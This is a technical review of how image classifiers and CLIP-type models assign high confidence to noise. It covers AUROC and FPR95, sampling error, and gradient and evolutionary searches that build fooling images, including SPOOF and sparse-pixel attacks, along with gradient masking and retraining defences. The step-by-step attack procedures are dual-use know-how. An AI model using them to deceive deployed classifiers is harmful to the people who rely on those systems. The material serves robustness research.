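A classifier can do very well on both AUROC and FPR95 and still be far too confident on noise. Suppose it gives 19 of 20 real images a confidence of at least 0.97, and one hard image 0.90. It gives ten noise images 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85. Of the 200 possible pairs of a real image and a noise image, the real image has the higher confidence in all 190 pairs with a clear image and in 5 of the 10 with the hard one, so the AUROC is 195/200, or 0.975. A threshold just below 0.97 accepts 95% of the real images and no noise, so the FPR95 is zero. Yet the mean maximal confidence on noise is 90%, and at a threshold of 0.5 the confident-label rate is 100%.

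This happens with real networks too. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.998 for an ordinary MNIST network, even though its confidence on noise averaged 46%.

Which measure matters depends on how people use the output. If a system rejects images below a threshold set to accept 95% of real images, FPR95 measures how often it accepts noise. Ranking real images above noise isn't enough for someone who reads 90% as nine chances in ten of being right, because a good ranking doesn't show that the percentages are accurate.

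### Networks tested in 2026

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) give all three measures for the ordinary networks they used as baselines for a new training method. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and ResNet-18, a larger one, on the other collections, including Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes).

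The reported figures are average confidences, which limit the share of images that can have a confident label, meaning one with confidence above 0.5. If the mean confidence is $m$, this share is at least $(m - 0.5)/0.5$, because confident images score at most 1 and the rest at most 0.5. With ten classes, the top confidence is never below 0.1, so the share is at most $(m - 0.1)/0.4$, because confident images score above 0.5 and the rest at least 0.1. The fourth column of the table applies these limits to uniform noise.

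| Training data | Mean confidence, real images | Mean confidence, uniform noise | Noise above 0.5 | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 27.2% | At most 43% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.0% | 85.8% | At least 71% | 0.91 | 80% |
| SVHN | 98.4% | 75.4% | At least 50% | 0.94 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 87.5% | At least 74% | 0.90 | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 74.8% | At least 49% | 0.70 | 98% |

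Ordinary networks still fail on noise, at least when trained on photographs or clothing. The MNIST network did much better than its 2014 counterpart, but it had a different design and its noise stayed within the valid pixel range, so the comparison doesn't show that networks have improved. A network can also have a high AUROC and still accept most noise. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.90, but a threshold that keeps 95% of the photographs also accepts 69% of the noise.

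Tang and colleagues also tried a second kind of noise, on which the CIFAR-100 network had a mean confidence of 92.2%, higher than on real photographs. The AUROC was still slightly above one half, at 0.54. This can happen when the network gives many photographs almost 100% confidence and others far less, while its confidence on noise stays close to the mean for noise. Results also vary between networks trained on the same data. *VOLTA* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a CIFAR-100 model against uniform noise, compared with 0.70 for Tang and colleagues' network.

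Some widely used image models have no list of classes, so they produce no labels to count. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave white noise to the DINO family of models, which learn from images without labels. They examined the models' features, the internal numbers that describe each patch of an image. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, the features formed strong, coherent patterns across the image, although independent pixels should produce features with no spatial pattern. Much of each pattern recurred from one noise image to the next. To measure a confident-label rate for such a model, a tester would first have to train a classifier on its features, and the rate would then describe the model and classifier together.

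### Sampling error

A rate measured on $N$ random images differs somewhat from the rate the tester would get with unlimited noise. For a measured rate $\hat r$, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{N}}.$$

For 98.35% of 10,000 images this is about 0.25 percentage points, and for 93.4% of 1,000 it is about 1.5.

The formula fails when the count is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, one can set an upper limit on the true rate $r$ by finding the value at which $N$ images would still have a 5% chance of producing no errors. Solving $(1-r)^N = 0.05$ gives roughly $r = 3/N$. The RBF network's zero in 10,000 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%. The Clopper–Pearson method extends this reasoning to any count and is the safer choice near 0% or 100%. *RRISE* (2026) uses it to put a lower bound on how often a frozen classifier gives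 the same label to noisy copies of one image.

Testing more noise usually takes little compute. Borji and Lin processed a million 32 × 32 images in about two minutes on one graphics processor, and zero errors in a million would lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.0003%. With small samples, it can be unclear whether a detector passes a test. *In or Out?* (2023) proposes a set of tests on simple synthetic images, with 400 samples each, and suggests that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of them. A measured rate of 12% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be above or below 10%.

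These margins apply to one set of frozen weights and don't cover differences between networks. Retraining from another random start gives a different network with its own rate. Comparing two training methods therefore requires several networks from each, even if each network is tested on ten thousand noise images.

The margins also cover only the kind of noise the tester drew. The calculation assumes that every image is an independent draw from one distribution, and it estimates how much of that distribution gets a confident label. Even a million samples of standard Gaussian noise on MNIST would include practically none with the vector length of a digit image, so finding no confident labels among them would put no limit on the rate for fainter noise.

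Papers use the name "Gaussian noise" for different distributions. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses 10,000 "Gaussian noise" images with values drawn with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so about 62% of the values are exactly 0 or 1. The 2014 noise was not clipped.

A low average can also hide a complete failure on images that the sampling rarely produces. Some detectors in *In or Out?* mostly passed a test on single-colour images but failed completely on plain black ones. A randomly chosen colour will almost never be black, yet a camera with its lens cap on produces a black image.

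## Pushing noise toward a chosen class with gradients

Counting confident labels on plain noise gives little information about classes that no noise image is confidently assigned to. In the 2014 CIFAR-10 test, none of the 1,000 noise images got a confident "airplane" or "truck" label. The images that the network would confidently label "truck" may all lie far from noise, or most noise images may lie close to one that random sampling misses.

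A targeted test can separate these cases. The tester chooses a class, alters each noise image to raise that class's probability, and calculates the targeted success rate, which is the share of images that end up above the threshold.

### One step, then a fresh draw

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed taking the gradient of the target class's probability, which has one number for each pixel, and adding a multiple of it to a Gaussian sample $x$:

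$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\nabla_x p_i(x).$$

Here $i$ is the target class and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient in one backward pass through the network. The sign version keeps only the direction for each pixel:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x p_i(x)\big).$$

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient then moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. The full procedure is a short loop:

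1. Draw a noise image.
2. Compute the gradient for the target class and take one step.
3. Clip the result to the valid pixel range, if the classifier's inputs have one.
4. Run the altered image through the classifier and stop if the target's probability is above the threshold.
5. Otherwise discard the image and start again with fresh noise, up to a fixed number of draws.

The 2014 paper gives the unsigned rule in its text but describes a sign step in a picture caption, and it gives no value for $\epsilon$ in either place. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose a rule and a value for $\epsilon$, and report both.

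### The gradient of a softmax probability

The choice between the two rules matters because of how softmax behaves when a probability is small. The logarithm of the target's probability is

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x \ln p_i = \nabla_x z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x z_j.$$

The gradient of $\ln p_i$ is the gradient of $p_i$ divided by $p_i$, so

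$$\nabla_x p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla_x z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x z_j\Big).$$

The bracket is the direction that raises the target's logit fastest relative to the probability-weighted average logit. The factor $p_i$ affects only the gradient's length. If the classifier gives the target a probability of one in a million, an unsigned step along this gradient is a million times shorter than the same step along the gradient of $\ln p_i$, and the image hardly changes. This is a serious weakness because a class that plain noise never reaches may well start with a probability near zero.

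Taking the sign of the gradient removes the factor, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change any signs. This fails only if $p_i$ rounds to exactly zero, which happens in 16-bit arithmetic when the target's logit is about 17 below the leading one. The computed gradient is then zero everywhere, and common software returns zero for the sign of zero, as Galloway and colleagues note. The image therefore doesn't change, and the classifier appears to pass.

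The log-probability is a better objective than the probability, provided the program computes it directly from the logits rather than from a rounded probability. When another class holds nearly all the probability, the gradient of $\ln p_i$ is close to the gradient of the target's logit minus that of the leading class's logit, so a small step raises the target's logit relative to the leading class's. If this fails, the tester can try the target's logit alone. Its gradient doesn't pass through softmax, so it doesn't shrink with the probability, but a step along it may raise another class's logit even more.

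### How a small step adds up

A linear classifier shows why one step can be enough. The gradient of a linear logit is its list of weights. If there are $n$ weights with an average size of $m$, a sign step raises the logit by $\epsilon m n$, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and a step of 0.1,

$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 \approx 3.9.$$

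Suppose that all ten logits were equal before the step, so that each class had a probability of 10%. If the other nine logits stay the same, the target's probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{3.92}}{e^{3.92}+9} \approx \frac{50.4}{59.4} \approx 85\%.$$

No pixel has moved by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random would typically change the logit by only about 0.18 (for weights with a bell-shaped distribution), because most of the changes cancel. Similar cancellation keeps the other nine logits roughly constant if their weights are unrelated to the target's.

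The unsigned rule with the same $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would raise the target's logit by only about 0.03 here. A value of $\epsilon$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

The step also has to be larger when there are more classes. Reaching 50% takes a sign step of about 0.06 with ten classes and about 0.18 with a thousand. Goodfellow and colleagues expected their method to work less often with more classes, since a step toward one class is then more likely to raise another.

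### The 2014 results on CIFAR-10

On the CIFAR-10 network, one step succeeded for an average of 75.3% of the noise samples across the ten classes. The success rate was 100% for frogs and trucks, 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class, and about 75% on average for the other seven.

"Frog" was the most common label on plain noise, so its result is unsurprising. The classifier never confidently labeled plain noise "truck", yet a single gradient step toward that class worked every time. The lack of confident labels for a class on plain noise therefore doesn't show that the class is hard to reach with gradients.

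Even airplanes take few attempts. If each draw succeeds with probability 0.247, the loop needs $1/0.247 \approx 4$ draws on average. To be 95% sure of at least one success, the tester needs $k$ draws with

$$1-(1-0.247)^k \ge 0.95, \qquad k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.753} \approx 10.6,$$

which means 11 draws.

Redrawing can change the reported score. By the same calculation, a tester who allows one draw per image would report 24.7% for airplanes, and one who allows up to 11 would report about 96% for the same network and step. The score should be reported with the success rate per draw and the maximum number of draws.

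### From one step to a hundred

In a nonlinear network, the gradient is accurate only near the image where it was computed, so a multi-step search takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. Galloway and colleagues did this in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, starting from Gaussian noise and taking 100 steps of size 0.01 toward each class.

The tests covered three networks for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. In each set, one network had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, in which the training program alters each picture to increase the network's error before the network learns from it. The adversarially trained networks came from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and were among the hardest to fool with small changes to real pictures. For each of the ten classes, each network assigned an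 altered noise image to that class with 100% confidence. The published images include one example per class for each network, which shows that such images exist but doesn't give a precise success rate.

The same study found much lower confidence in small networks trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After 100 steps, an MNIST network had confidence between 35% and 52%. A CIFAR-10 network trained with both weight decay and adversarial training had confidence between 29% and 54%, but it classified only 56% of real test pictures correctly.

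Weight decay can lower confidence without making the network any better at recognising noise. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, by Galloway and colleagues, explains why. In a network of $l$ layers with rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero) and no added constants, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies every logit by $\lambda^l$. Cutting the weights of a four-layer network by 10% therefore multiplies the logits by about 0.66. With ten classes, a logit lead of 4 over every other class gives 86% confidence. After the cut, the lead is 2.6 and the confidence is 61%. The order of the classes stays the same, and confidence on real pictures falls too, so low confidence on altered noise is reassuring only if confidence on real pictures is still clearly higher.

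*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* also contains a one-step test on CIFAR-10. For each step size from 0 to 255 (the full pixel range), Galloway and colleagues took 1,000 uniform noise images and moved every image toward each of the ten classes in turn. They compared a small four-layer network trained with weight decay to an adversarially trained network with over 200 times as many parameters.

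The small network's success rate peaked at a step of about 20 when success meant that the target was the top label. At a step of 16 the rate was close to that peak, but it was 0% when success required the target's probability to pass a threshold of 0.5. The noise often moved to the intended class without the network becoming confident about it. Counting by top label also has a baseline of 10%, because every image has one top label before any step, and that label matches exactly one of the ten targets. The paper treats being the top label as equivalent to having a probability above 1/10, but a class with a probability of 15% can easily come second.

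For the large network, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, which limits what a single straight step can achieve. The 100-step search, however, had brought the same network to maximum confidence.

Even the small network's 0% depends on how the search is run. When Galloway and colleagues took 50 steps from nearly grey noise, its confidence reached between 41% and 81%. A version without weight decay reached 32% to 63%, so weight decay didn't lower confidence in this comparison. The resulting images had started to resemble objects, which affects whether the predictions count as errors. *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) shows fooling images started from noise of two strengths. The network with weight decay gave cleaner images there than the one without, but its margin over the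 next class was still 100%.

### Distal adversarial tests

Later work often calls these images "distal adversarials", because they lie far from the training pictures. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until the model assigned a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. Both an ordinary convolutional network and an adversarially trained one reached that confidence on unrecognisable images.

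The noise images did not reach the test's 90% confidence threshold on Schott and colleagues' own model, ABS. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and compares the image with all ten. It also adds a constant to each class's score before normalising, so the probabilities become nearly equal when no digit fits. They set the constant so that the median confidence on real digits was 90%, so about half of real digits would also miss the threshold. They also warned that the structure of ABS blocks the normal calculation of gradients, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

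In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) started from uniform noise and raised the network's confidence in whichever class was easiest to raise, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10. A change of 0.03 is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, so the altered image is still plainly noise. They set each network's confidence threshold to accept 99% of the real images it classified correctly, then measured how much of the adversarial noise passed.

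| Training data | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 87.1% | 81.0% to 86.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 72.5% to 78.5% |

Adversarial training helped very little, but a network that Stutz and colleagues trained to lower its confidence on altered images accepted none of this noise. The percentages include any noise that would have been accepted before the search altered it. Reporting the rate before and after the search would show how much the search raised it.

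In a much larger test, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used gradient ascent on the target class's log-probability to alter noise for 18 CIFAR-10 networks that varied widely in their resistance to adversarial examples. They started from uniform noise, clipped the pixels after every step and stopped when the target class's probability passed 90%. The search succeeded for all but two combinations of network and class. The more resistant networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to real pictures they classify correctly, which is less than they assigned to the altered noise.

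Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far each noise image had moved. For ordinary networks, the squared distance was close to zero. For the most resistant networks it was about 600, compared with about 512 between two unrelated uniform noise images, so reaching a confident image meant replacing almost all of the original noise. The search doesn't look for the nearest confident image, so a closer one may exist.

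They found the same weakness in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. White noise scored about 0.25 against short descriptions, and photographs that matched the descriptions scored about 0.3. The search raised the noise's score to 0.6, both for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

### Step size, restarts and clipping

The step size and the number of steps together determine how much an image can change. One hundred sign steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 1, which is the whole range for MNIST but less than half a percent of a 0 to 255 scale. The faint CIFAR-10 noise in Galloway and colleagues' 100-step test could still change a great deal, because the networks stretched each image to full contrast before classifying it. The tester should report the step size in the units of the starting noise, along with any later rescaling.

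Steps that are too large can jump back and forth across the best point. Stutz and colleagues accepted a step only if it raised the confidence, and otherwise reduced the step size. They also kept the best image from the whole search instead of the last one. Attacks on adversarially trained networks took 200 steps, while attacks on their own network took up to 1,000.

Many searches add momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. Stutz and colleagues used it, and Salvatore and colleagues sometimes needed momentum or added noise for the search to succeed on more resistant networks. However, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) reports that momentum made it harder to build distal examples for ImageNet networks, so the search is worth trying both with and without it.

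A restart runs the search again from a different image. How much restarts help depends on the network. On real pictures, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* found that searches ended at many different points but with very similar results, so one start was nearly as good as many. Restarts helped more when Stutz and colleagues tested their own network on SVHN pictures. The most effective single search produced an error rate of 23.6%, while taking the most damaging result for each picture across 84 searches gave 39.1%.

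Clipping can weaken a step. In shuffled MNIST digits, nearly every pixel is black or white and can move in only one direction. If the gradient pushes half of them in the blocked direction, the logit in the linear example rises by about 2 instead of 3.9, and the target class's probability reaches 44% instead of 85%. A tester using a 50% threshold would record a pass. In that example, a larger step helps but more steps don't, because the blocked pixels still can't move.

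The program should clip pixel values during the search, round the final image to the format the classifier would receive, and then measure confidence. Otherwise a success may depend on pixel values that format can't store.

### When a weak search looks like a sound network

The most serious error in a targeted test is to treat a failed search as evidence that the network is robust. This happened with adversarial examples when defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the attacks' failure to unusually large logits at the input to softmax. They scaled the logits down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST images. The new attacks in Carlini and Wagner (2016),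 *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, raised the success rate to 100%.

Researchers call this fault gradient masking. Confident errors exist, but the gradient is missing or points the wrong way. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with gradient masking because searching them would have taken far more computation, so their near-complete success applies only to networks without it.

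Suppose a network labels at least one real photograph of an airplane "airplane" with more than 90% confidence. A perfect search that can change the noise without limit could always reach that photograph. If the network is sound, the search would find only images that people recognise as airplanes, but it would still find one. A search that finds nothing above 90% has therefore stopped too early, and the tester has learned little about the network. When the search has a distance limit, finding nothing may instead mean that no such image exists within the limit.

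Several checks are cheap:

- Record how far the images moved and whether the target's log-probability rose. An image that hasn't moved points to a zero gradient.
- Run the same code on an ordinary network, which should fail the test.
- Increase the number of steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising.
- Repeat the search with the logit as the objective.

No single method is reliable for every network. Schott and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with an attack that uses only the network's decisions, and found that changing real digits by a median distance of 1.4 was enough to fool it. An earlier evaluation without this attack had put the distance above 5.

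Images built on one network can also reveal gradient masking in another. If they fool the second network more often than a search on its own gradients does, those gradients are probably masked. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* reports results for 4,000 distal examples, each aimed at a random ImageNet class. When the images were built with a standard 200-step search on ResNet-50, the target was the top label for 10.1% of them on DenseNet-121 and 6.1% on VGG-16. Chance would give about 0.1%.

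A search that uses no gradients avoids the problem, but current classifiers fail this kind of test too. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) fooled a vision transformer on all thousand ImageNet classes using only the model's output probabilities.

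## Searching for fooling images without gradients

A tester who sees only a classifier's output probabilities can search for fooling images by changing an image repeatedly and keeping each change that raises the chosen class's probability. This is the right test when the classifier runs on someone else's server, when its gradients may be masked, or when it has no gradients, as with a random forest. The search takes many attempts because each query only shows whether one change helped, whereas a gradient gives a direction for every pixel at once.

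The probabilities need enough decimal places to show small changes. An undecided classifier with a thousand classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1%. If the server rounds to whole percentages, the target class stays at 0% after most changes to the image, so the search has no basis for choosing between them.

### Evolving images for every class at once

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which searches for all the classes together. It keeps an archive with the best image so far for each class and repeats four steps:

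1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Mutate it, which means changing it at random.
3. Run the new image through the network and read the probability of every class.
4. Wherever the new image beats the archived one for a class, put it in the archive instead.

Each run through the network therefore tests an image against every class, and a descendant of the best "lizard" image can become the best "starfish" image.

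The effect a mutation can have depends on the encoding, which is the form in which the program stores an image. The direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number and starts from uniform noise. Each number starts with a 10% chance of mutating, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like static.

The indirect encoding stores each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's colour, using functions such as sines and Gaussians. A sine of the vertical position gives repeating stripes, and a Gaussian of the horizontal position gives left-right symmetry. Evolution changes the network's weights and connections and gradually adds units, so one mutation can alter the whole picture in a regular way.

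### The 2014 results

On MNIST, both encodings quickly produced fooling images. With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the classifier labeled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

Fooling AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network trained on ImageNet, was harder. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across the thousand classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, slightly above AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

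The search had the most trouble finding fooling images for dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have learned these animals better because ImageNet has many pictures of them. Alternatively, a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel may also raise the scores for others, so softmax splits the probability among them. If the second explanation is right, a low score on these classes is weak evidence that the network is sound, because it could still assign a high total probability to dogs.

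*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* also used gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus very faint Gaussian noise and continuing until the classifier's confidence in the target class reached 99.99%. This produced mostly unrecognisable images for a range of classes. Gradient ascent changes the same pixels as the direct encoding, so for those classes, a low score from evolution with that encoding reflected the weakness of the search.

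### SPOOF: one pixel channel at a time

A decade later, Gupta and colleagues replaced the whole evolutionary apparatus with a hill climber, a search that holds a single image and accepts only improvements. Their method, SPOOF, works like this:

1. Start with a completely black image and choose a target class.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
3. Give that channel a random value between 0 and 1.
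4. Run the image through the classifier. Keep the change if the target's probability rose, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

The search was limited to 50,000 queries per class. The tests covered AlexNet, ResNet-50, which is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others.

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Success rate | Pixels changed (median) |
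|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 89.1% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 96.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 100% | 3.62% |

For the two convolutional networks, the mean confidence is far below the median because a minority of classes stayed at low confidence. The transformer had almost no such classes, and its median confidence passed 95% after only 13,700 queries.

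The paper gives no confidence threshold for its success rate. In one of the comparison runs on AlexNet, the success rate was 65.4% and the median confidence was 25.9%. At least half of the classes therefore had a confidence of 25.9% or less, so the threshold can't have been 50%. The rate probably counts classes where the target became the top label.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the 2014 searches on all three networks, at roughly the original budgets and again at 50,000 queries per class. The table gives median confidences.

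| Network | Direct, 8,000 queries | Direct, 50,000 | CPPN, 2,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 | SPOOF, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet row shows that the direct encoding can produce fooling images on ImageNet. The search had seemed to fail there, but with about six times as many queries it reached near-certainty for the typical class. A tester who stopped at the 2014 budget would have wrongly concluded that the network was resistant.

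SPOOF's main advantages are simplicity and speed. Running it on all thousand AlexNet classes took 12 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for direct evolution and 74 hours for the CPPN version. However, direct evolution beat SPOOF on AlexNet at the same budget.

The transformer, ViT-B/16, was the easiest network to fool with SPOOF and with the direct encoding, but AlexNet was easier to fool at the original CPPN budget. These results cover only one transformer, which dates from 2020, so they are weak evidence about transformers in general.

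SPOOF's performance also depended on the starting image. It worked best from black, slightly more slowly from white, and worst from random pixels, where ResNet-50 was the hardest model to fool but the transformer was still fooled. The limited number of attempts may partly explain the weaker results from noise. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 channel values, so 50,000 attempts that each change one value can alter at most a third of them, and most of the starting noise remains. A failed SPOOF search from noise may therefore only mean that there were too few attempts to move the image far.

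### Five pixels on a plain background

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, limited the search much more. They define a sparse fooling image as a single flat colour with a small, fixed number of altered pixels. They searched with differential evolution, which keeps a group of candidates and makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. Each candidate lists the positions and colours of the altered pixels.

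A linear classifier with two classes shows how so few pixels can be enough. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two classes' weights for pixel $i$. On a black canvas all the pixels are 0, so turning on the pixels in a set $I$ at full brightness gives the first class a lead of $\sum_{i \in I}\delta_i$ (leaving out constants). Its confidence reaches $M$ when

$$\sum_{i \in I}\delta_i \ge \ln\frac{M}{1-M}.$$

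For 90% confidence, the right-hand side is 2.2. Five pixels are enough if their weight differences average 0.44, and 25 pixels are enough if the average is 0.09. The search can choose the pixels with the largest differences.

On CIFAR-10, changing five pixels of a black image was enough to raise the average confidence of VGG16, a convolutional network, to about 99% for each of the ten classes. On a blue background, confidence for "car", "dog", "horse" and "truck" stayed at 0% even with 125 pixels changed. A gradient method with no fixed pixel limit did produce blue images that VGG16 classified as cars, so such images exist and the evolutionary search had missed them.

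The empty canvas is worth classifying before any search, because the classifier may already be confident about it. VGG16 gave plain red a 97% probability of being a plane, so a search that starts there and ends at 99% has added only two percentage points.

Kumano and colleagues suspected that max pooling, a step that keeps the strongest signal in each small area and discards its exact position, makes networks easier to fool. They compared two MNIST networks that differed only in this step. Five pixels on a black background fooled both networks for every digit, so removing pooling did not make the network safe. On grey or white backgrounds, the network with pooling was still fooled for nearly all digits, while the one without it mostly stayed near 0%.

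They also tested a capsule network, a design meant to preserve how parts fit together. On MNIST, its confidence on sparse images never exceeded 21%, but its average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so the low maximum is not reassuring.

For almost every ImageNet class, altering five pixels failed to fool ResNet-50. After a much longer search, Kumano and colleagues found one grey image with ten altered pixels that the network classified as a centipede with 91% confidence. Dogs and cats were again among the hardest targets, and the researchers give the same softmax explanation.

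### Was evolution overkill?

Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary searches overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet. They compared tens of thousands of generations of evolution with a handful of Gaussian samples, each given one gradient step. But this comparison mixes datasets, because their samples were for CIFAR-10, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't test, while the 20,000 generations covered a thousand ImageNet classes at once. On MNIST, evolution needed fewer than 50 generations.

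For small images the objection mostly holds, since static alone or a single gradient step is usually enough to fool the classifier. But without gradients, plain noise samples produce no fooling images for some classes, such as "8" for the 2014 MNIST network. A short search can find them. SPOOF raised an MNIST network's confidence to 99.68% within 500 queries per digit, changing about a fifth of the pixels.

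On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues have the better case. Nobody in the 2014 exchange tested plain Gaussian samples there, but when Borji and Lin ran ResNet-152 on a million noise images, more than half of its classes were never predicted. Reaching a chosen class takes some kind of search, but a hill climber is enough, and anyone with access to the gradients can use them instead of evolution.

Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed the rich geometric patterns in the evolved images to the encoding, and denied that only such patterns could fool a network. The ImageNet evidence in 2014 seemed to count against this, because patterned images reached 88% confidence and static only 22%. The claim has held up well, since the longer runs of direct evolution and SPOOF's scattered dots have now reached the same confidence without patterns.

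### Retraining on the images that the search found

To try to make the network harder to fool, Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN fooling images to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and searched again. They got opposite results on their two datasets.

One MNIST experiment trained 15 networks in turn, adding images that had fooled the earlier networks to each new training set. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. New searches still found images that fooled the retrained networks. The median confidence for these images was above 97% for 12 of the 14 retrained networks and never fell below 72%. Accuracy on real digits hardly changed.

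On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. The retraining gave no protection without that imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

The retrained network seems to have learned to recognise the style of CPPN images. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, a website where people breed CPPN images by picking the ones they like. It put 45 of them in the fooling class. The low score of 11.7% therefore applies to CPPN searches and is weak evidence of how the network would handle static or scattered dots.

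Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each of their three networks on 10,000 fooling images, then allowed SPOOF 150,000 queries per class because confidence was still rising at 50,000. Final median confidence was 97.2% for AlexNet, 99.7% for ResNet-50 and 99.99% for the transformer. They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience.

That conclusion is too broad, because they retrained only the final layer. This layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, which stayed frozen. If a fooling image produces nearly the same features as a photograph of a dog, no choice of final weights can separate the two. Kumano and colleagues found something similar in VGG16, where sparse fooling images lay near real images of the target class in a two-dimensional projection of the second-to-last layer.

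The two groups' AlexNet results can be compared fairly directly because both ran the CPPN search for 5,000 generations before and after retraining with similar numbers of fooling images.

| Retraining of AlexNet | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network (Nguyen and colleagues) | 88.1% | 11.7% |
| Final layer only (Gupta and colleagues) | 90.8% | 84.0% |

Even retraining only the final layer sometimes helped. On ResNet-50, it reduced the median for direct evolution from 79.5% to 2.6%, but SPOOF still fooled the retrained model.

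Kumano and colleagues retrained VGG16 four times on sparse images with black backgrounds. Each retrained network recognised every held-out sparse image from the earlier searches, but new searches against the four networks still succeeded 62%, 89%, 35% and 19% of the time, down from 99% for the original. When they changed the background to white, the success rate against the last network rose to 99%. Tests of a retrained classifier should therefore include a new search that uses a different method or starting canvas from the one that produced its training images.

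### Models that match images instead of labelling them

CLIP-type models turn an image and a caption into lists of numbers called embeddings, and score the match by the cosine similarity between them. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Photographs and their correct captions typically score about 0.3, so much higher scores are possible.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for single images that match many captions at once. Their search raises the lowest of an image's similarities to the chosen captions, so that none is neglected. The version without gradients uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that learns promising search directions from earlier candidates. Searching 150,528 pixel values this way would be impractical, so they searched 3,136 numbers that a ready-made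 image decoder turns into a picture.

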